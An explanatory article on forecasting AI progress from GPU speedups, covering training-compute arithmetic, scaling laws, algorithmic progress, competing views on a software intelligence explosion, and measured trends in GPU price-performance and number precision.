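# Forecasting neural-network progress from GPU speedups

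## How a faster chip can change a neural network

Companies train most neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs, a term that in AI often includes similar chips such as Google's TPUs). These chips get faster and cheaper per operation every year. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence rely on that trend because it is easier to measure than progress in the networks themselves. But faster chips don't automatically lead to better networks, since developers have to decide how to use the extra speed. Chip speed is also only one of several things that have been growing at once.

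### What the chip does during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It works in layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights (a matrix), applies a simple operation to each result and passes the new list to the next layer. A language model takes text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities are useless.

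Training repeats a cycle. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the layers to predict each next token. A formula compares these predictions with the actual tokens to produce the loss, a single number that measures error. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run processes trillions of tokens this way.

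The arithmetic is easy to count. A layer that connects 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass through that layer takes about 8.4 million FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The backward pass costs about twice as much again, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The reason is that the chip has to calculate two sets of quantities for each layer, one for its weights and one to pass back to the layer before. The update itself is usually small enough to ignore. That makes about six FLOP per weight per token, the rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also used:

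training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 650 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, but marks it as speculative. Epoch estimates that the original 2017 transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 7×10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly seven million times less.

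Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the share at 99.8% in one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. GPUs suit this work because each number in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so thousands of arithmetic units can work at the same time without needing each other's results. Nvidia's H100, a modern GPU, is designed for this, with 132 cores that specialise in matrix multiplication next to a block of fast memory (*How to Think About GPUs*, in Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*).

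The other reason is that fetching a number from memory takes time, so a chip runs at full speed only if it does plenty of arithmetic on each number it fetches. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates that an H100 needs roughly 300 FLOP for every byte it loads. Multiplying large matrices meets that requirement once the chip handles about 300 tokens together. Multiplying two single lists of numbers gives half a FLOP per byte, which is far too little. This explains why, in the BERT measurements, the 0.2% of the arithmetic that was not matrix multiplication took 39% of the time.

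### From chip speed to training time

How long a run takes follows from four quantities:

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real run achieves, typically 30–50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI.

A training run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP might use 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about the speed of an H100), at 40% utilisation. Together the chips would deliver 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and use about 35 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which the run would cost between about $50 million and $100 million.

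Now suppose that a new chip doubles the real speed, meaning peak speed times utilisation. (If peak speed doubles and utilisation falls from 40% to 20%, nothing has changed.) The lab can do any of the following:

- Finish sooner. The same model is ready in about 14 days.
- Train with more compute. The run still takes 29 days but uses 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Run more experiments. Half the chips complete the original run in 29 days, and the other 25,000 are free for research. At the same utilisation they could manage a hundred trial runs at one-hundredth of the full size.

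Price matters as well as speed. If a chip that is twice as fast rents for the same amount per hour, the original run costs half as much. If it rents for double, the run finishes sooner but costs the same, and a larger run needs a larger budget.

Although chips have become faster, labs have mostly not used them to finish training sooner. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. This growth cannot continue for long, because a lab that commits to a very long run misses the better chips and methods that arrive during it. In Epoch's simple model of this trade-off, the longest sensible run is about nine months. If the trend continues, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027, give or take two years.

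Experiments take more of the computing budget than the final run does. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, using financial disclosures from Z.ai and MiniMax and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The shares of FLOP could differ from these shares of spending, because experiments probably use their chips less efficiently. Still, at companies like these, a faster chip mostly speeds up experiments. Faster chips also make it practical to run experiments at the scale of earlier flagship models. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month.

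### What more compute buys

If the lab does spend the gain on a larger run, the model improves, and regularly enough that researchers fit formulas to the improvement. These are scaling laws. The basic form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

where the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, A is a constant and the exponent α sets how quickly extra compute pays off. Kaplan and colleagues fitted transformers without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.050. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of about 3%. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Halving it takes twenty doublings, which is a millionfold increase. In a language model the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a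 typical probability of 13.5%, and one doubling raises that to about 14.5%.

The exponent is less constant than this suggests. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published fits and finds that nearly all give an exponent near 0.05 when fitted without a floor on the loss. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study reported 0.154, but that exponent applies only to the part of the loss above a floor of 1.69. For a model with a loss of 2.0, doubling compute would remove a tenth of the remaining 0.31, or under 2% of the total. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the best fit is a curve that flattens, with an exponent of only about 0.03 at the large end. Those experiments stopped at around 10²¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times below a run like the one above, so they are weak evidence that the largest models would show the same flattening.

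Scaling laws predict loss well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of computer code from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But scaling laws do not predict whether a model can write a working program or pass an exam. For that, forecasters usually rely on a rougher assumption, that measured ability rises by a similar amount each time compute doubles, which is why so much of the subject is about counting doublings.

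### Getting more from the same compute

Compute is not the only way to lower the loss. Better network designs, training methods and data reduce the FLOP that a given level of ability requires. The yearly fall in that requirement is algorithmic progress, also called software progress. Epoch AI defines effective compute to match, as the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. An example in two lines:

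If last year's method needed 5×10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of ability and this year's needs 2.5×10²⁵, this year's method is twice as efficient. A lab that spends 5×10²⁵ FLOP on this year's method then has an effective compute of 2 × 5×10²⁵ = 10²⁶ FLOP.

The lab ends up where it would have been with last year's method and chips twice as fast.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the effect in a real product. It outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, although it very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, where new techniques for step-by-step reasoning had cut the compute needed for the earlier stage roughly tenfold. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5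 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The definition assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, but some methods help large runs far more than small ones. It also fails for distillation, in which a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it does not help the lab with the largest model build a more capable one.

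### Four sources of growth

Effective compute can rise because chips get better, labs spend more, runs last longer, or algorithms improve. Epoch AI has measured the components of raw training compute for the largest models since 2018, and a separate Epoch AI study from 2024 covers algorithms for language models.

| Source | What it changes | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Peak FLOP/s of each chip | 1.41× |
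| More spending | Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Longer runs | Training time | 1.53× |
| Better algorithms and data | FLOP needed for a given ability | About 2.8× (need halves every 8 months) |

Raw training compute grew by about 4.2× a year, a little more than the product of the first three rows, because Epoch does not have every figure for every model. These growth rates multiply, so the fair way to compare their contributions is by logarithms. Measured this way, faster chips account for just over a quarter of the growth in raw compute and about a seventh of the growth in effective compute. The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain figure in the table. Epoch's more recent review of the evidence puts it nearer 10× a year, with a plausible range from 2× to 50×. At 10×, faster chips account for about a tenth of the growth in effective compute.

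The rows of the table partly overlap. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive counts as better hardware in the first row, although the buyer has just spent more. Longer runs also cost more. Using more chips for more time multiplies chip-hours by about 2.6 a year. This roughly agrees with Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had risen 2.4× a year since 2016. Spending has not slowed since. Epoch AI reported on its *AI scaling* page in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, though those totals are not limited to training.

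Each source of growth also has its own limit. Budgets are limited by what investors will pay, run length by a nine-month ceiling, and chips by physics and manufacturing. A forecast that extends only the GPU trend leaves out most of the growth, while one that extends total growth assumes that all four sources will keep growing.

Using a GPU trend to forecast when new applications will arrive takes several steps. Faster chips must first speed up training, by an amount that depends on utilisation. Faster training then speeds up research only to the extent that researchers were short of compute rather than ideas, data or time. Finally, better models and cheaper computation must make the applications practical. An error at any step carries through to the forecast date.

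## Four views of what faster GPUs bring

Few researchers dispute that GPUs get faster and cheaper every year, but they disagree about how this affects AI progress. Some think compute sets the pace, so trends in compute can nearly stand in for trends in AI ability. Others expect software to improve faster than hardware once AI systems do most of the research. Several researchers counter that better algorithms also depend on compute and would come more slowly if compute grew more slowly. Some critics doubt that anyone can predict when AI will reach a given level of ability from hardware or software trends. Researchers sometimes move between these views. For example, Tom Davidson, who argues that software could advance rapidly on its own, earlier published a forecast based on compute trends.

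### Compute sets the pace

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and set off the modern boom in neural networks. In that year's ImageNet contest, the five best guesses of an AlexNet variant missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two consumer GPUs with 3 GB of memory each.

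The paper's introduction ends by forecasting that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". The evidence was that smaller networks did worse. Removing any one of the convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, hurt performance, although none of them held more than 1% of the network's weights. The error rate was also 1.2 percentage points higher for a version trained on one GPU with half as many pattern detectors in each of these layers. Network size was limited by GPU memory and by how long the researchers were willing to train, so better GPUs would allow larger networks that performed better.

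The forecast held up, but it was about data as well as faster GPUs. The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images, so it tended to memorise the images instead of learning from them. To counter this, Krizhevsky and colleagues added shifted and mirrored copies of each image and randomly switched off half the neurons in some layers during training. A faster GPU would have allowed a larger network, which would have made the memorising worse.

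Part of the speed came from software. The team replaced the usual smooth function inside each neuron with a simpler one that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a small test, a network with the simpler function reached the same training error in a sixth of the steps. At the 1.41× annual improvement in chips that Epoch AI has measured since 2018, a sixfold speedup from hardware would take about five years.

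Rich Sutton, a pioneer of methods by which programs learn from trial and error, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had won by a large margin. The available compute hardly changes during a single project, so researchers try to do better by building in what people already know about chess or grammar. This helps at first. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, and a few years later a simpler method with far more compute overtakes the hand-built one, which has become too complicated to use the extra power.

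Sutton's examples come from several areas of AI. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

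This is a strong argument about which ideas survive, but it does not imply that ideas are unimportant, as people sometimes assume. Someone still had to invent search and learning methods that improve with more compute. Some human knowledge also remains in the methods. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in an assumption about images. Krizhevsky and colleagues had defended that choice by arguing that even a dataset as large as ImageNet could not fully specify the task.

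Sutton gives no dates, but forecasters have tried to estimate them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute a human-level system would need, using the human brain and other biological quantities as guides, and then worked out when a developer could afford it. Her central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks much too late, mainly because algorithms improved far faster than she assumed. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that her premises were still sound. As she expected, progress since 2020 has come largely from giant data centres, and better methods have multiplied the effect of compute.

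The view that compute sets the pace of progress no longer implies that GPU speed does, at least while budgets keep rising. AlexNet was trained on only two GPUs in 2012, so its successors depended heavily on the next generation of chips. A company with billions of dollars can buy more chips instead, and faster ones have supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Over several decades, Sutton's version is safer, because budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever. Most of the growth in compute would then have to come from the falling cost of computation.

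### Software can run ahead of hardware

AI companies employ people to think of better algorithms, write the code and run the experiments. If AI systems did all of this, each improvement they found would let the same chips run more copies of the AI researchers, or smarter ones, and these would find the next improvement sooner. Davidson and Daniel Eth, who made this argument in a 2025 report, call the result a software intelligence explosion, which would need no new hardware.

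Such a loop speeds up or dies out depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the second takes four months, the third takes less than three, and infinitely many fit into 18 months. In reality, limits on how efficient an algorithm can be would end the series. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the first three take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress keeps slowing rather than exploding.

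Machine learning is an experimental subject, so however many AI researchers a lab has, they need chips to test their ideas. Davidson calls this the best argument against an intelligence explosion and answers it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. His central answer is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let a lab run more of them on a fixed stock of chips. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability.

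A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs give useful answers, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of these can be run. Davidson responds that over the past ten years the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

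The remaining answers are more speculative. Economists have estimated how far extra workers can make up for a shortage of machines. Applied to AI research, their estimates would cap the speedup at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. But those estimates describe firms that add more workers of the same kind, while AI researchers would also get smarter and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of how much insiders value talent. Davidson adds that there are several ways to improve AI, including small experiments, better software around a model and training data that models help to produce, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to hold back progress.

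In a Forethought note, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the 2.8× a year that Epoch AI estimated for algorithmic progress, the same gain would take about eleven years. Davidson expects limited compute to matter little in the early stages, but thinks it could well stop the growth after a few tenfold gains.

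The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives more weight to the quality of research decisions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating coding helps less and less, because the lab runs out of chips to test the code on. Better taste keeps helping, because it gets more out of each experiment. In some simulations, gains in taste alone keep progress accelerating, and AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and further progress has to wait for more compute.

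In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic.

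METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR as "confident" that faster scaling of training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speedup, and gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup.

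That is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence about what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock was not fixed. METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute but not its ordinary growth, and Anthropic's total spending on compute, including for experiments, has been growing about 4× a year. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

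Outsiders cannot check the part of METR's review most relevant to chips, the analysis of whether algorithms, compute or data could block progress. Anthropic redacted it, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no sign that any of the three would block progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the review. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a road map for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

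Even people who take the report seriously infer different dates from it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters now treat a possibility as the baseline.

### Compute limits software too

A large speedup in one part of research can produce a small speedup overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only some of the labour in research, and better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms are also only part of progress, perhaps 60–80% of it. METR's later figure is well above this estimate, so either AI now helps with much more than engineering or one of the estimates is wrong.

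Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took the role of compute to its limit. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, counted by how long the task takes a human expert. For a 50% success rate, the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their argument has three steps:

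1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so it rises with both training compute and better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and compute limits how many experiments a lab can run.
3. Time horizons and research compute have both grown at steady rates, so the ratio between the two rates should stay the same in future.

In symbols,

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

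If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven, because final training runs would grow less and researchers would find better algorithms more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and ability by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while the compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, although the line flattened somewhat at the top. They don't regard this as decisive, and it tests only the first step of the argument, from compute to ability. The claim that experiments alone drive better algorithms, which Davidson disputes, remains an assumption.

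Under that assumption, slower compute growth causes long delays. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which would delay an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model assumes no software-only explosion, so it can't count as evidence against one. It does give an idea of how much a compute slowdown would delay progress if no such explosion happens.

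Work on where algorithmic gains have arisen supports the second step. Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the design of language models since about 2017 and ran small tests. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, summarizes the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and reports that the largest advances, above all the transformer, brought gains only with a lot of compute.

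Josephson also grants Davidson's historical point that algorithmic progress has not slowed as near-full-size experiments became scarcer. But "small" experiments have grown too. A trial on a few hundred H100s is small next to a full training run, but it is far larger than most researchers could have managed a few years ago and may be large enough to reveal which ideas will work at full scale. If so, the absolute size of experiments matters more than their size relative to the largest run. A lab with a frozen stock of chips could then keep finding ideas that show up at today's experimental scale while missing those that need a larger one. As Davidson argues, more efficient training would still let the lab do more with the same chips, but only if the efficient methods also work in the larger experiments.

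The clearest test would be a lab whose AI researchers improved while its stock of chips stayed the same. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is such a lab, because both are still adding compute quickly. For now, the two sides mostly disagree about how far software could progress before a lack of compute stopped it. This dispute is narrower than it first appears, because the AI Futures Project's own model includes a shortage of compute for experiments, and Davidson thinks a hard limit is plausible.

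### Neither trend fixes a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought Cotra's whole method was mistaken. Astral Codex Ten describes two of his objections. He did not trust the biological guides Cotra used to estimate how much compute a human-level system would need. He also expected a new approach to overturn the calculation, one too different from existing methods to count as a steady gain in efficiency. Similarly, a yearly rate of improvement in the methods of 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, would have been a poor guide to engineers' ability to build one by 1920.

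The objection is compatible with advanced AI arriving soon. Yudkowsky expected it sooner than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, many people would look for better ones in the meantime and someone would probably succeed.

Alexander replies that no such break has happened. The scaling laws have mostly held, and he counts only two sharp bends in the trends so far. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast. Time horizons began to rise faster in 2024, when developers found ways for models to use more computation on each answer by reasoning step by step. Alexander thinks the second bend is too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. He also argues that the doubtful biological guides hardly mattered, because dropping all but the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the result,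 though this does not show that the brain was the right guide.

The 2024 change is harder to dismiss than Alexander allows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster in 2022 who looked only at training compute would have missed the acceleration. But the gain still depended on having the chips, because reasoning models turn more computation into better answers, which is the kind of method Sutton predicted would win. The change fits both accounts about equally well.

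Alexander also replies to people who treat a forecast's failure as a reason to relax. If nobody can be sure of a date, advanced AI could come earlier than forecast as well as later. The main error in Cotra's forecast, for example, made its date too late.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption goes only as fast as people, firms and institutions can change. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electricity because owners had to reorganise buildings and jobs around electric motors, not just replace the steam engine. Similarly, a faster GPU can produce a better model without changing how a hospital trains its staff or who is liable when the model makes a mistake. Adoption should be even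 slower where errors are dangerous. A GPU trend might therefore predict AI's capabilities fairly well but be a poor guide to when AI will change the economy.

One reply is based on revenue growth. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2025 at about $20 billion, growing 4.1× a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The *Model* acknowledges that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but still gives it some weight. Revenue growth shows that customers are buying AI quickly, but not that they have reorganised their work around it, which was the slow part of adopting electricity.

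The stronger reply is that AI research does not need outside customers. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers already use the company's models, mostly as assistants. If that use is enough to speed up development of the next model, AI capabilities can advance quickly while most of the economy is still learning to use the last one. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not stop an intelligence explosion inside a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply outside the lab, where most practical applications are.

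### If GPUs stopped improving tomorrow

If future GPUs were no faster or cheaper than today's best, training compute would grow about 3× a year instead of 4.2×. Larger budgets, longer runs and better algorithms would still add to effective compute, which has grown about 12× a year by Epoch AI's estimates.

The views differ mainly on what happens to algorithms. If algorithms improve independently of compute, effective compute still grows about 8× a year. If algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it falls from 2.8× to about 2.2× a year, and effective compute grows 6× to 7×. The time horizon would then double every nine or ten months instead of every seven. The table extends each argument to this case, beyond what its supporters have forecast.

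| View | At first | Once budgets stop growing too |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sets the pace | Effective compute grows about 8× a year instead of 12× | Only better algorithms still add to it |
| Software can run ahead of hardware | Little change, because AI researchers keep improving the algorithms | Progress speeds up on the same chips, or stalls for lack of experiments |
| Compute limits software too | Effective compute grows 6–7× a year | Algorithmic progress fades as well |
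| Neither trend fixes a date | Yudkowsky: a new idea could still arrive in any year. Narayanan and Kapoor: the economy changes at about the same speed, because firms are still learning to use existing models | The same |

The views part on five questions:

1. How fast are GPUs still improving, and how long can that continue? This matters most if compute sets the pace, and least to anyone who expects software to take over.
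2. How much of a new chip's speed reaches a real training run? Forecasts that turn chip trends into dates assume that most of it does.
3. How much progress comes from better algorithms, and does finding them take ever larger experiments? Davidson and Josephson read the same history differently.
4. Is research short of compute, or of people and ideas? If it is short of people and ideas, AI researchers could speed it up a great deal on the chips that already exist.
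5. How soon does cheaper computation lead to applications that people use? Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay, while forecasters who extend the growth in revenue expect a short one.

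## How fast GPUs are improving, and how long that can last

Published estimates of how fast GPUs improve range from about 26% to 138% a year. Much of the spread comes from whether they measure performance per chip or performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the peak performance of the 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Over those nine years, performance per chip grew about 80% a year and performance per dollar about 49% a year.

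Which rate of improvement matters depends on what is scarce. A lab with a fixed budget cares about speed per dollar, one whose data centre has no spare electricity cares more about speed per watt, and one that cannot get more chips cares most about speed per chip. All of these rates also depend on the number format the chip uses for arithmetic.

### Number precision

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). The FP32 format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the rough size and 23 for the digits, 32 in total, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. FP16 uses 16 bits and gives about three. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, and a 4-bit format only 16. For example, a 4-bit format that holds only whole numbers must round 1.5 to 1 or 2, an error of a third.

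Neural networks tolerate this low precision surprisingly well, because each output is a sum of thousands of products and many of the rounding errors cancel. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained hardware support for FP16 in 2016, and 16-bit training became normal. The newest chips also have fast 8-bit and 4-bit modes.

Using fewer bits per number makes a chip faster for two reasons. First, multiplication takes much less work. As in long multiplication by hand, the circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the digits cuts the work to a quarter. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that on an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one takes 1.1, and the 16-bit circuit needs about a fifth of the area. Second, the same connection to memory delivers twice as many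 numbers per second when each is half as long.

When the number of bits halves, the rest of the chip shrinks less than the multiplier, so peak speed usually doubles rather than quadruples. The H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16 and 2×10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic. An advertised speed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of bits.

Multiplying the speed by the number of bits can correct for this. The US government's export controls on AI chips use this score, called Total Processing Performance. Counted in trillions, the H100 scores 16,000 at either precision, so a company cannot raise the score by quoting a speed at half the bits.

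### What the measurements show

In a 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted an exponential trend to their FP32 speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year. The 26 GPUs on the list that researchers commonly used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. The GPUs that offered the best value in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years, which is growth of about 26% a year.

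The researchers trusted the 2.46-year figure most. Labs may have moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the machine-learning group seem to improve faster than the chips did. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, which was about right.

FP32 speed is now a poor guide to training, and the list covered many GPUs that nobody uses for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, covers only the chips that dominate the field. It uses the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. FP16 speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years. Release prices doubled about every five years, so FP16 speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year. The per-dollar figure leaves out about a third of the chips because the researchers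 could not find reliable prices for them.

Memory improved much more slowly. Its capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If the trends held for ten years, a chip would do arithmetic about 125 times as fast but receive data from memory only about eight times as fast. This is one reason real training runs do not get the full benefit of a faster chip.

Epoch AI's figures for FP16 are lower, at 36% a year for speed and 30% for speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Epoch covers about 170 devices, some rarely used, from many companies. It also tracks a chip's ordinary cores separately from its matrix cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster, and for chips without FP16 hardware they use the FP32 speed. Their trend line therefore includes a roughly tenfold jump from FP16 hardware and matrix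 cores combined.

Their figure better describes what buyers of Nvidia chips got, but it is less safe as a forecast, because extending a straight line through a one-off jump means assuming that similar jumps will keep coming.

The most recent measurement is based on the chips companies actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the bit-adjusted performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, and divided it by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Price-performance grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

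That growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 the rate was only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200. It then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The 49% is an average over one period of slow growth and one change of generation. The confidence interval measures how well the line fits those three years and is of little use for predicting the next three.

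| What is measured | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed per dollar | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 26 of these used in machine learning | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Bit-adjusted speed per dollar, weighted by sales | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| FP16 speed per dollar | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
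| FP16 speed per watt | Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year | 55% | 1.6 years |
| FP16 speed per chip | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | The same 102 GPUs | 23% | 3.4 years |

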